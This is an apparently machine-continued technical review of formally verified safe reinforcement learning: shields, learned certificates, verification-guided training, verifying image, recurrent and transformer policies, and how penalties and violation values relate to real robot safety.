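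The program then adjusts the reward for each violation or success. The adjustment depends on how deep inside the rule's region the state lies, and can also depend on the gap. Training ends when the verifier has proved every rule and the policy has stopped improving.

The gap differs from the violation value because a single bad input can keep the gap at 5 even when the policy satisfies the rule almost everywhere. Measuring the gap also takes a lot of computation, since every step of the search is a full verification, so the program measures it for only one number in each rule.

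Yang and colleagues also argue that their adjustment leaves the best policy for the original reward unchanged. If so, when that policy breaks the safety rule, the adjustment cannot make a safe policy score higher than it.

On the same six tasks, Reintrainer's policies satisfied every property, though ordinary training already did so on three of them. Yang and colleagues also report that Trainify's policies failed on Mountain Car, CartPole and Tora, a cart on a spring. Several of the properties they tested differed from Trainify's, so these failures do not necessarily contradict the earlier proofs. The set-ups probably differed too, because on a swinging-pendulum task they measured a reward of −329 for Trainify with its original settings, while Jin and colleagues had reported −131.

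### A network with a provable substitute

Trainify and Reintrainer can produce a safe policy at the end of training, but they let the agent make unsafe moves along the way. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, introduced REVEL to prevent this. REVEL pairs the network with a shield, a separate component that replaces unsafe actions while the policy runs. The shield divides the state space into regions and applies a simple linear formula in each. This makes it easy enough to verify that the program can find an invariant set, which the system never leaves while the shield is in control. At every step, the agent follows this rule:

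- if every state that could follow the network's action lies in the invariant set, take that action;
- otherwise, take the shield's action.

Suppose a wall begins at position 1.5, and wheel slip can shift the robot by up to 0.05 per step. The shield has a backup move of −0.1 times the robot's position, which keeps the robot between −1 and 1. At position 0.8, the network proposes a move of 0.15. The robot would end up between 0.9 and 1.0, so the shield allows the move. If the network proposes 0.4 instead, the robot could reach 1.25, which is outside that range, so the shield uses the backup move and shifts the robot back by 0.08.

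That second move would not have hit the wall. The same shield also keeps the robot between −1.4 and 1.4, and this larger set would have allowed the move. The moves the network can make therefore depend on which set the program can prove the robot stays within.

REVEL starts from a shield that someone has built by hand and repeats three steps:

1. It trains a network to imitate the current shield.
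2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning, with the shield in place.
3. It fits a new shield to the improved policy, accepting only shields it can prove safe.

None of these steps requires a proof about a network. The guarantee depends only on the shield and its invariant set, so changing the network's weights cannot invalidate it.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks against DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, and CPO, which limits expected cost. Both baselines broke the safety rule during training on eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run. REVEL's performance matched or beat DDPG's on seven tasks. On four tasks, it also beat a version of REVEL that never updated its shield, two of them by a wide margin.

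The main drawback was computing time. On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time building shields, and the slowest run took over seven hours. This was still better than trying to verify the networks themselves in 2020, when Anderson and colleagues could not verify even one of their networks within half an hour.

The researchers also had to build a worst-case model of each environment by hand, and they tested safety over a limited time. The network has no safety guarantee without its shield. It learns nothing useful from steps where the shield takes over, and the theoretical limit on REVEL's error grows with the share of such steps.

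### Policies that are easy to verify

Another option is to replace the network with a decision tree, as *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does. The tree compares one input with a threshold at each branch and ends in an action. As in Trainify, the state space is divided into boxes with one action each, but here the training algorithm learns the boundaries.

The verifier computes reachable sets step by step, cutting them along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action. When a piece leaves the safe set, the program traces it back to an earlier point (ten steps earlier for CartPole). Half of the next training episodes begin in the regions it finds this way. ε-retrain similarly restarts episodes where the agent has failed, but this verifier can find a dangerous region before the agent fails there.

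On CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with these restarts. The same loop without them reached at least 85.2, so much of the gain came from further training and from rejecting any new tree that the verifier could prove safe for fewer steps than the old one. The restarts may help more than these figures suggest, because 40 of the 48 runs with restarts ended when the verifier ran out of memory. The gains in safety lowered the average return from 496 to 423 with the restarts, and to 477 without them.

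Results were better on Mountain Car. With the restarts, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every starting position, compared with 46 without them. The return rose from 84 to 92.

König and colleagues also show that a high return does not guarantee safety. They checked six CartPole policies with nearly perfect returns, and the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One of the six failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so an ordinary test of a thousand episodes would almost certainly miss these failures.

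A verified tree needs no shield when it runs, but the proof still depends on known equations of motion and becomes harder as the tree or the number of inputs grows.

### Certificates that fall at every step

A certificate is a function V that gives every state a number, somewhat like a height. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, use one for a spacecraft that has to dock with another while obeying a speed limit. It must meet four conditions:

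- V is at most β at every starting state;
- V is at least α at every unsafe state, where α is greater than β;
- V never falls below some minimum m;
- from every state outside the goal where V is at most β, one step lowers V by at least ε.

If a run's value starts at or below β, it can only fall until the run reaches the goal, so the run never enters an unsafe state on the way. The value can't fall forever, so the run must reach the goal within (β − m)/ε steps, which is at most 100 steps for β = 1, m = 0 and ε = 0.01. The verifier only has to check one step from each state, so errors do not compound over a long horizon.

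A second network learns V alongside the policy, with a penalty for each sampled state that breaks a condition. Sampling can't prove that the conditions hold throughout the region, so a verifier then checks all of it, usually by dividing it into cells. If interval bounds show that V lies between 0.50 and 0.52 in one cell and between 0.45 and 0.47 one step later, then V falls by at least 0.03 from every state in that cell. Mandal and colleagues check each cell with Marabou, an exact verifier, add any counterexamples to the training data and train again.

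This approach produced a proof that the spacecraft stays safe and docks. The researchers had also made verification easier by cutting the hidden layers from 256 units to 20 and the maximum starting distance from 150 metres to 5.

Other methods did worse on the same task. With one of them, Mandal and colleagues proved that the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards its target, but not that it arrives. They also tried a graph of grid cells, similar to Trainify's, and kept finding loops in it even as they made the cells smaller.

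If the motion is partly random, V may occasionally rise, so the proof can only require it to fall on average. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses a V that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least λ in unsafe states. A gambler who starts with one coin in a game that loses money on average has at most a 1/λ chance of ever holding λ coins. By the same argument, V has at most a 1/λ chance of ever reaching λ, so the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

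Žikelić and colleagues improve this to

1 − qᴺ / λ,

where q is the factor by which V shrinks on average at each step, and N is a lower limit on the number of steps it would take to reach an unsafe state. With λ = 100, q = 0.99 and their other example values, the guarantee rises from 99% to about 99.86%.

The guarantees in their experiment were much weaker. An agent had to cross a building with nine rooms, and the method could not certify any single policy for the whole trip, so the researchers split it into shorter trips, each with its own policy and certificate. One move to a neighbouring room had a guaranteed success rate of 75.1%, and a move across two rooms had 57.7%. These rates multiply across moves, so three moves at 72% each would guarantee only about 37% for the whole trip. The true success rate is probably much higher, since none of the simulated runs shown for the final three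 policies hit a wall.

### Shielding only where the proof fails

A shield that checks every action can be slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on Particle World, where an agent moves around obstacles in two dimensions. The shield replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions but made episodes take 31 to 40 times as much computing time. Leaving out the shield was also unsafe, because exact verification found unsafe inputs for all five of the best policies, even though none of them collided in 100 test runs.

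They verify the trained policy region by region and run the shield only where the proof fails. First, the sampling method ε-ProVe divides the inputs into boxes that are probably safe and boxes that may not be. Marabou then checks the probably safe boxes, and any box with a counterexample is treated as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe boxes, too many to search quickly at every step, so the program merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged boxes may include some safe states, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

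The table gives the range over five policies per task. The last two columns show computing time relative to the same policy without a shield.

| Task | Steps with shield active | Time with full shield | Time with guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 28.6% to 44.5% | 31.1 to 40.0 times | 13.1 to 21.5 times |
| Robot navigation | 1.3% to 61.7% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

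The method therefore avoided 55% to 71% of the shield calls in Particle World and 38% to 99% in robot navigation. But the researchers skipped the exact verification there to save time, so the navigation results have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee.

Verifying each Particle World policy took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours on a computing cluster, which is far too slow to repeat during training. But a policy with fewer violations should need the shield less often, so a training method that reduces violations without eliminating them could reduce the computation needed for exact protection. Corsi and colleagues plan to bring their method into training, but they did not test this in the study.

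### Falling back on a trusted controller

Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, start with a fallback controller known to reach the goal, though perhaps inefficiently. Their CALF-Wrapper switches between this controller and a learned policy. It keeps a reference value from the critic, the network that predicts future reward. If the critic's current prediction exceeds the reference by at least a threshold ν, the learned policy acts and the prediction becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the learned policy acts with a probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback acts in the remaining cases.

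The learned policy gets only a limited number of turns. Suppose the critic's prediction starts at −400 and can never exceed 0. With ν = 1, the prediction can pass the reference by the required amount at most 400 times. If the probability of a random turn starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% per step, there will be about 100 random turns on average. Eventually the fallback takes over permanently and, by assumption, reaches the goal.

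This needs no model of the dynamics beyond any used to prove that the fallback works. But the fallback must reach the goal from every state, including any that the learned policy leads to. In its basic form, the guarantee also has no deadline. If the random turns become rare only very slowly, the learned policy can control almost all of a short episode, so the guarantee means little for that episode. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not prevent violations of safety constraints, so a robot could hit several walls before reaching its goal.

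### Comparing the costs

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Model of the dynamics | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainify | Network together with its boxes | Exact equations | Number of boxes |
| Reintrainer | Network, for the chosen rules | Only for rules over several steps | Repeated full verification |
| REVEL | Agent with its shield | Worst-case limits | Building new shields |
| VESPA | Decision tree, for a limited time | Exact equations | Memory, and some reward on CartPole |
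| Learned certificates | Policy, until it reaches the goal | Equations, with any randomness | Small networks or weak probabilities |
| Guided shielding | Policy with its shield | Needed to write the rules | Computing time at every step |
| CALF-Wrapper | Eventual arrival at the goal | None beyond the fallback's own proof | No protection on the way |

Most of these methods need a model, so they can't be used for the laser robot in an unmapped arena. But the robot's rules concern only one decision at a time, so a very simple shield would work. Whenever an obstacle is close in front, the program could remove "forward" from the list of actions and let the robot take the best remaining one. The robot would then obey that rule exactly, with no verification and almost no extra computation.

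This shield would fail only where the rules together forbid every action. It would also leave the network unchanged, so a policy that keeps choosing "forward" near walls would have to fall back on its second-ranked action every time, and training would have done little to make that action a good one.

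## Does the approach work for policies that use images, memory or language?

Most of the policies in these experiments have a few layers and between two and 24 inputs. Policies that steer by camera, remember what they saw earlier or write text are usually much larger.

Policies with more inputs and layers are harder to verify because bounds get looser and branch and bound has more pieces to check. Better algorithms and hardware can partly offset this, but a faster verifier doesn't make the safety property easier to specify. "Front laser between 0 and 0.05" describes a hazard because the input is a distance, whereas a single pixel or a single number in a network's memory has no such meaning.

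### Images

A greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 inputs, so splitting each input's range in half gives more than 10³⁸ pieces. Random sampling avoids this, but it still needs a region to sample from, and a box around an image is a poor choice.

Suppose the sun comes out and every pixel brightens by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. A box that lets each pixel change by up to 0.2 contains the sunny image, but only at one corner. Random draws change each pixel independently, so the changes mostly cancel and the average brightness typically moves by only about 0.01. A sampled check would therefore test almost nothing like the sunny scene, because nearly all its inputs would be the original scene with added noise. Computed bounds cover the sunny image, but they also cover all the noisy ones, so a proof can fail because of images that no camera would produce.

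Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, avoided this problem for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained a second network, the generator, to draw the camera image for any given position and heading. It also takes two latent variables, which stand for other differences between images, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. They then connected the generator to the policy to form a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The safety property is then simply that the aircraft stays on the runway.

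The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each real training image to the nearest image the generator could produce. A small distance is encouraging, but it does not prove that the policy would respond to both images in the same way.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied the idea to a car that must brake before an obstacle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an existing generator for greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The full analysis took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, nearly all of it for those cells, which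 is far too long to repeat during training.

They built their own generator for colour images, whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting. The verifier lets these quantities change independently at every step, 20 times a second. This keeps the proofs valid for the generated images, but it may also prevent some proofs, because the verifier has to allow for flickering light that would never occur. The verifier settled just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

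Their generator takes under a minute to train and does not depend on the policy, so a training program could keep using it as the policy changes. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead uses a model that matches the real camera only in the features that affect the controller's actions. That is an easier target for a finished policy, but those features can change with every update during training.

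#### Training through a camera model

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, did use computed bounds to train image-based policies. They started from a network that imitates a conventional steering controller, then trained it with the loss

L = λ₁ · L_imitation + λ₂ · (|U| + |B|) / (K − 1),

where U and B are the computed upper and lower limits on the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane over K steps. The first term keeps the policy close to the original controller, and the second pulls in the limits. As in the earlier work by Wu and colleagues, K grows during training.

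The final check covers all values of the latent variables but only a sample of 2,000 starting states. After allowing for sampling error, even a perfect score would guarantee only about a 97% probability of a safe run, at 95% confidence. The trained policies had higher guaranteed probabilities of safety than three baselines, including Wu and colleagues' method, and earned about as much reward. The tests included a small physical car.

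This is the closest published equivalent to the vehicle and drone experiments, but it uses imitation instead of learning from reward, and its greyscale images are only 8 by 16 pixels. The guarantee also assumes that every real image is within ε of one the generator can produce for the same state. Ma and colleagues adapted the generator to the physical car using 400 labelled photographs, which is little evidence that the assumption holds for every possible image.

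#### Compact representations

Another option is to compress each image into a latent state, a shorter list of numbers, and learn how that state changes with each action. This requires no labelled positions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a latent state of 544 numbers, still far too many for an exact safety analysis, so it learns an approximation. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines a latent state with reachable sets and conformal margins to give a probabilistic guarantee. It uses these to plan actions while the robot runs.

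The compressed state may also leave out the quantity that a safety rule depends on. An ordinary camera does not show how hot a pan is, so a state learned from its images cannot be used to check a rule about hot pans. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reduces this problem by adding data from other sensors during training.

### Memory

A recurrent policy has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as a memory. Its action depends on this hidden state h as well as the current observation o. Marzari and colleagues therefore define a violation in their 2026 survey as

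there is some h in H* for which f(h, o) is unsafe,

where f is the policy and H* contains only the hidden states that some possible history can produce. The difficulty is working out what H* contains.

Suppose a robot's memory has two numbers. The first, a, is 1 if its last turn was to the left, and the second, b, is 1 if it was to the right. The other number is always 0. Near a wall, "forward" beats the best other action by

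a + b − 1.5.

The lead is −0.5 after either turn, so the robot never drives forward. Interval bounds allow a and b to each take any value from 0 to 1, so both could equal 1, which would mean the last turn was both left and right. The upper limit on the lead is then 0.5, and the verdict is "undecided".

A sampled check is worse here because, if it draws a and b at random from the box, it reports a violation value of 12.5% even though no real history leads to a violation. Using that value as a penalty would punish a safe policy. The laser robot did not have this problem because the engineer chose the region for every input, whereas part of a recurrent policy's input comes from the network itself.

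A training program could instead collect hidden states from real episodes. These states would all be reachable, but the collection would miss rare and dangerous histories. It would also soon be out of date, because each update changes how the network encodes its past and which situations it encounters.

According to the survey, existing methods either reduce the memory to a finite number of states or assume known equations of motion. The number of states in a finite-state model can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. Standard verifiers usually unroll the network for a fixed number of steps and change its inputs slightly, so they do not capture uncertainty about what the agent remembers.

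Teams of agents make this harder. For cooperating agents that act separately, Marzari and colleagues count a violation if any one agent can reach a hidden state in which it breaks the rule. A verifier can then check the agents in parallel. But rules for individuals may not make the team safe. Two robots can each follow a sensible rule about entering an empty corridor and still meet in the middle. The survey leaves open when individual rules are enough. Each agent's possible histories also depend on its teammates' actions, and the teammates keep changing during training too.

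### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, read a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers compare tokens by multiplying numbers computed from one token by numbers computed from another. A function called softmax then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer outputs a weighted average. A ReLU network becomes linear once a verifier has fixed which units are on, but attention stays nonlinear, so splitting on units is no longer enough to complete the verification.

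Take a product q · k, where both numbers lie between −1 and 1. Linear bound propagation has to replace it with a flat plane. Two valid upper planes are

1 + q − k and 1 − q + k.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly this value, but the first gives 3. The reverse is true at the opposite corner. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two planes and adjusts the mixture by gradient, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. On text classifiers with six layers, this certified changes to a word up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. On one dataset, the average time rose from 11 to 974 seconds.

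Softmax causes a different problem, because the weights it gives to tokens must add up to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, the ranges allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5. But the lower limits add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always has the largest weight.

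*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact minimum of a softmax-weighted average when each score has its own range. For a small network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, this raised the share of images certified from 20.3% to 77.8% when each pixel could change by 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

Attention also slowed the verification of the braking car. In about ten hours of computing, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe when a convolutional network estimated the distance to the obstacle. They proved 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with a larger one, although the larger one was more than twice as accurate.

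The largest transformers with results over a region of inputs appear to be versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Zhang and colleagues checked next-word predictions in the version with 124 million parameters and attention patterns in the version with 355 million. For the larger version, they certified 41.1% of the patterns, at about 45 minutes per example, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might hold. Results that span several layers are not strict proofs because they rely on a sampled estimate of the approximation error, multiplied by a safety factor, but the researchers found no counterexample in 450 tests.

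The regions are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues put their typical disturbances at 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A region that small contains no other sentence, so a certificate for it doesn't cover the model's response to a paraphrase.

### Language models trained with formal checks

Several recent projects use formal checks as rewards for language models, but they check what the model wrote and not the model itself. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to write plans for robots. A task might require tightening one nut before another. They kept a safety rule only if it ruled out an ordinary plan but left a safe alternative, so that a model could not succeed by ignoring it. A program checks each plan and gives a reward:

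| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| Impossible action | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Broken safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe, but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safe and reaches the goal | 1 |

Within each range, plans that get closer to the goal score higher. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples four plans for each task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This can reward an unsafe plan. If three plans contain impossible actions and score −0.8, while the fourth breaks a safety rule and scores −0.5, the average is −0.725 and training makes the unsafe plan more likely. The effect should fade as the model starts to produce safe plans. After training, 70.5% to 76.0% of plans passed every check, so Xu and colleagues also run the checker during use and prompt the model to repair plans that fail.

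Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, score the sequence of tool calls that an agent makes, using rules in temporal logic such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". The score is

1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules),

and it makes up half of the reward. Training a model with 4 billion parameters this way raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 on types of task it had not seen. Because the score is an average, a model can make up for breaking one rule by keeping many others. That is acceptable for the arithmetic procedures they tested, but risky if one of the rules prevents serious harm.

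*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a 2026 thesis, trains language models on feedback from program verifiers. A verifier's proof can cover every input to a program the model has written, but it applies only to that program, and the model's next one may be wrong.

In other work on language models, a "verifier" may not prove anything. The verifier in *Self-ReSET* (2026) labels a finished response as safe or unsafe, and *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses another language model as the judge.

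*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a rule, accounting for every possible response. The program explores the responses as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished one. If finished responses that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 0.6 and those that break it have 0.1, the true probability of satisfying the rule lies between 0.6 and 0.9. These bounds are sound, and Wadhwa and colleagues computed them for models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method can handle models this large because the prompt is fixed, so the program can run the model normally without bounding its layers' outputs. For claims about many prompts, they sample prompts and give a statistical guarantee. They use the method to evaluate finished models, not to train them.

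As of December 2026, no published work appears to train a language model against a check covering all inputs in a specified region. One reason is that nobody has a good way to define the region. A box around a sentence's numerical encoding contains either no other sentence or mostly points that correspond to no text, and a set such as "all requests for dangerous instructions" doesn't form a box. *AutoSpec*, a 2026 paper on rules for language-model agents that shares its name with the 2024 method, calls verification before deployment "intractable" because the inputs are open-ended. A system that accepts only a fixed list of commands would avoid this difficulty, since a program could bound the responses to each command in turn.

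## How much does a relaxed check constrain what the policy learns?

If training ends with a sampled violation value of zero, concluding that the robot is safe still requires several separate assumptions. The estimate has to be close to the true violation value, and the inputs in the precondition region have to resemble the situations the robot gets into. A series of individually safe decisions has to produce a safe run. Obeying the rule has to bring the agent more reward than breaking it, or training will favor breaking it. Finally, the rule has to describe the real hazard.

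The estimate is the smallest of these concerns. When it is computed from fresh random samples, it is close to the true value with a known confidence. Its main weakness is that the samples can miss very rare violations. Marzari points out that if the share of inputs that violate the property shrinks exponentially as the network and its input region grow, the number of samples needed to find a violation grows exponentially. He considers an exact check crucial before deploying a trained policy.

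### Where the robot goes

The violation value v gives every input in the region equal weight, but a running robot doesn't. Write p(x) for the density of the states in which the robot makes its decisions inside the region, and u(x) for the uniform density over the region. Let M be the largest value of p(x)/u(x), and let B be the part of the region where the policy breaks the rule. The chance that a decision inside the region breaks the rule is then

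∫_B p(x) dx ≤ M · ∫_B u(x) dx = M · v.

If the robot visits the region evenly, M is 1 and the risk equals the violation value v. If its states instead fill a smaller box, covering half the range of each of the thirteen inputs, M is 2¹³, or 8,192. After 10,000 clean samples, an engineer can be 99% confident that v is below 0.046%, but multiplying by 8,192 gives an upper limit on the risk of 377%, which rules out nothing. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 3.8 million clean samples.

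In a real arena, M is infinite if the obstacles stay still. The robot's position, its heading and the goal's position then determine all thirteen inputs. Those are only five numbers, so the states the robot can meet form a five-dimensional surface, which has no volume, inside a thirteen-dimensional box. Sensor noise makes M finite, though probably still enormous. Strictly speaking, a small violation value therefore puts no useful limit on the robot's risk unless we know something about where the violations lie.

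Violations may well lie where the agent seldom goes, because training penalises those it encounters. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, found some evidence of this. They trained a simulated surgical arm to lift fatty tissue off a kidney tumour, with a penalty of 1 whenever its tip left a safe workspace or the arm touched an organ. Formal verification of the finished policy found violations on an average of 3.07% of inputs across eleven rules, and on 24.4% for the rule that protects the spine. When they compared the unsafe states with those the arm visited in 1,000 ordinary episodes, the unsafe ones lay mostly in a corner that the arm rarely entered. The comparison covers only two of the input variables, so it is suggestive at best, but the violation percentages here probably overstate the danger in normal use.

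The policy also chooses which states it visits, as Marzari and colleagues stress in their survey. A robot that learns to keep its distance from obstacles will collide less often, even if its decisions beside an obstacle are as bad as before. The violation value does not reflect that improvement. An update can also make collisions more frequent by sending the robot down a corridor it used to avoid, where its decisions were already unsafe.

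One response is to draw the test inputs from states the robot has visited, which brings M close to 1. But the sample then contains only familiar situations, and a written rule is useful mainly because it covers hazards the agent hasn't met yet. Marzari and colleagues took an intermediate approach when they tested ε-retrain, formally verifying finished navigation policies inside the boxes drawn around earlier collisions.

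### A thousand decisions

Suppose the chance of breaking the rule really is 0.046% per decision. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 0.00046)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

For the laser robot, that is two full-length episodes spent entirely next to obstacles.

Successive decisions are not independent, since the robot's readings change little from one step to the next. Without assuming independence, we can only add up the individual chances, which gives an upper limit of 46%. If violations always came in runs of ten, because a robot that enters a bad patch stays there for a while, the figure would drop to about 4.5%. The same rate per decision can therefore produce very different numbers of bad episodes.

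A policy can also obey every one-step rule and still fail. Amir and colleagues trained policies with a penalty of 1 for collisions, selected 780 that reached the target in at least 96% of their training episodes, and checked each one with an exact verifier. Only 28 obeyed all three collision rules, and 26 of those could get stuck turning on the spot forever, which left two that passed every check. A check over several steps, like the verified horizons computed for drones, avoids multiplying small risks together, but it needs a model of how the system moves.

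### When breaking the rule still pays

A penalty changes the agent's best policy only if it outweighs the reward for breaking the rule. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example in which the best policy goes straight to an unsafe state when the penalty for entering it is 1, but goes to a safe state when the penalty is anything above 2.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, a large enough fixed, finite penalty on failure makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can be avoided. These policies also earn as much as any safe policy could, and larger penalties have the same property. However, engineers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and an arbitrarily large one can make the agent explore badly.

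The required size depends on how long an unsafe action takes to cause harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers unsafe states that trap the agent and cost it C at every later step. If each ordinary reward lies between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to a trap within H steps, it is enough that

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 0.11 when the trap is ten steps away, for a total penalty of 10.6 on arrival. At a hundred steps, the total is 173. The penalty must grow with distance because the agent discounts later harm.

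A simple calculation shows how far the violation penalty can reduce violations before it becomes too small to deter a shortcut. Suppose every decision beside an obstacle offers a shortcut worth 0.05 in reward, and the policy takes it on a fraction q of the region. Let the robot visit the region evenly, and let the penalty follow each collision, as it does with CROP. The violation value is then q, so each shortcut earns 0.05 and costs q. The average gain per decision is

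q · (0.05 − q),

which is largest at q = 0.025. Even the best possible policy breaks the rule on 2.5% of the region. PPO would do worse, because it treats the penalty as a fixed number and keeps favouring the shortcut for as long as q is below 0.05. It would settle near 5%.

With a fixed penalty of 1, the average gain is q · (0.05 − 1), which is largest at q = 0. The fixed penalty is therefore the stronger deterrent once violations are rare. Adding a constant of at least 0.05 to the violation penalty would have the same effect.

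Real shortcuts vary in value, and training seldom finds the best policy. Marchesini and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to give any safety guarantee for this kind of training, with either their own method or constrained ones, because neural networks violate the assumptions behind the theory. We can only find out how well a penalty has worked by testing the trained policies.

### The rule and the hazard

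A policy can obey a rule and still do harm if the rule describes the danger badly. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer a simulated camera capsule through the colon. The policy receives the camera image as a four-by-four grid of brightness values. Tissue close to the camera's light looks bright, so the researchers used brightness as a proxy for distance. If the squares along one edge of the image have values between 0.8 and 1 and the others are at most 0.6, the capsule must not steer towards that edge.

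A proof of this rule applies only to brightness. It does not cover a wall with a brightness of 0.7, because no rule applies to that value, or a nearby wall that looks dark for some other reason. The researchers plan to study changes in lighting, fluids and polyps.

The violation value also depends on the region the designer chooses. In his thesis, Marzari tightened the boxes for three hand-written navigation rules, and he notes that this is why the violation values differ from those in his earlier papers. A violation value of 1% therefore means little without the region it refers to, and comparing values from different studies is risky.

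### Exact checks of finished navigation policies

After training the policies in their 2023 study, Marchesini and colleagues checked them with formal verification. The table shows the summed violation values for the three rules about obstacles ahead, to the left and to the right.

| Trained with | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| No safety signal | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Fixed cost of 1 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
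| Violation penalty | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| LPPO | 1.17 | 0.37 |

(The paper prints 1.21 for LPPO with fixed obstacles, but its three entries add up to 1.17.)

Policies trained against the sampled check probably still broke each rule on about 37% of its region with fixed obstacles and about 10% with moving ones. These percentages assume that the figures in the published table, which gives no unit, are fractions. Read that way, the table shows gaps between the violation penalty and the fixed cost of 3.3 and 4.3 percentage points per rule in the two arenas. The study reports similar gaps at the end of training, with the violation penalty 2.2 and 4.6 points lower.

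With fixed obstacles, the violation penalty did better than the fixed cost, but by a margin well within the variation between runs. Even the policies with no safety signal were only slightly worse, although they had the most collisions during training. This may be because the robots reduced their penalties mainly by keeping away from obstacles. Moving obstacles can approach a robot even when it keeps away, which may be why the safety signals made more difference with them. The study did not test either explanation.

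The extended study found much lower values. Its policies used more lasers and learned from CROP's properties. Marzari checked the best policies against the tightened hand-written rules. The first four columns of the table are for fixed obstacles.

| Trained with | Ahead | Right | Left | Mean | Mean, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 1 | 2.1% | 6% | 0.7% | 2.93% | 0.1% |
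| Violation penalty | 1.12% | 1.81% | 0.1% | 1.01% | 0.03% |
| RCPO | 1.7% | 0.82% | 0.89% | 1.14% | 0.16% |
| LPPO | 1.83% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| P3O | 1.26% | 0.67% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.08% |

The violation penalty has the lowest mean in both arenas. In the arena with fixed obstacles, most of its lead over the fixed cost comes from the rule about turning right, where the fixed cost did unusually badly. Its lead over the other three methods is about a tenth of a percentage point, and all three did better than the violation penalty on that rule. Marzari mentions this only for LPPO, and explains that LPPO's policy stood still. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

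As in the earlier CROP comparison, the policies mostly obeyed hand-written rules they had never trained on. But this time Marzari used information from CROP's properties to tighten the test boxes, which may have favoured CROP.

The order of the first two rows is also the reverse of what the shortcut calculation predicts. The fixed cost should drive violations to zero, but it left the most violations. These policies were probably still far from optimal. If so, the quality of the feedback during training matters more than which policy is optimal.

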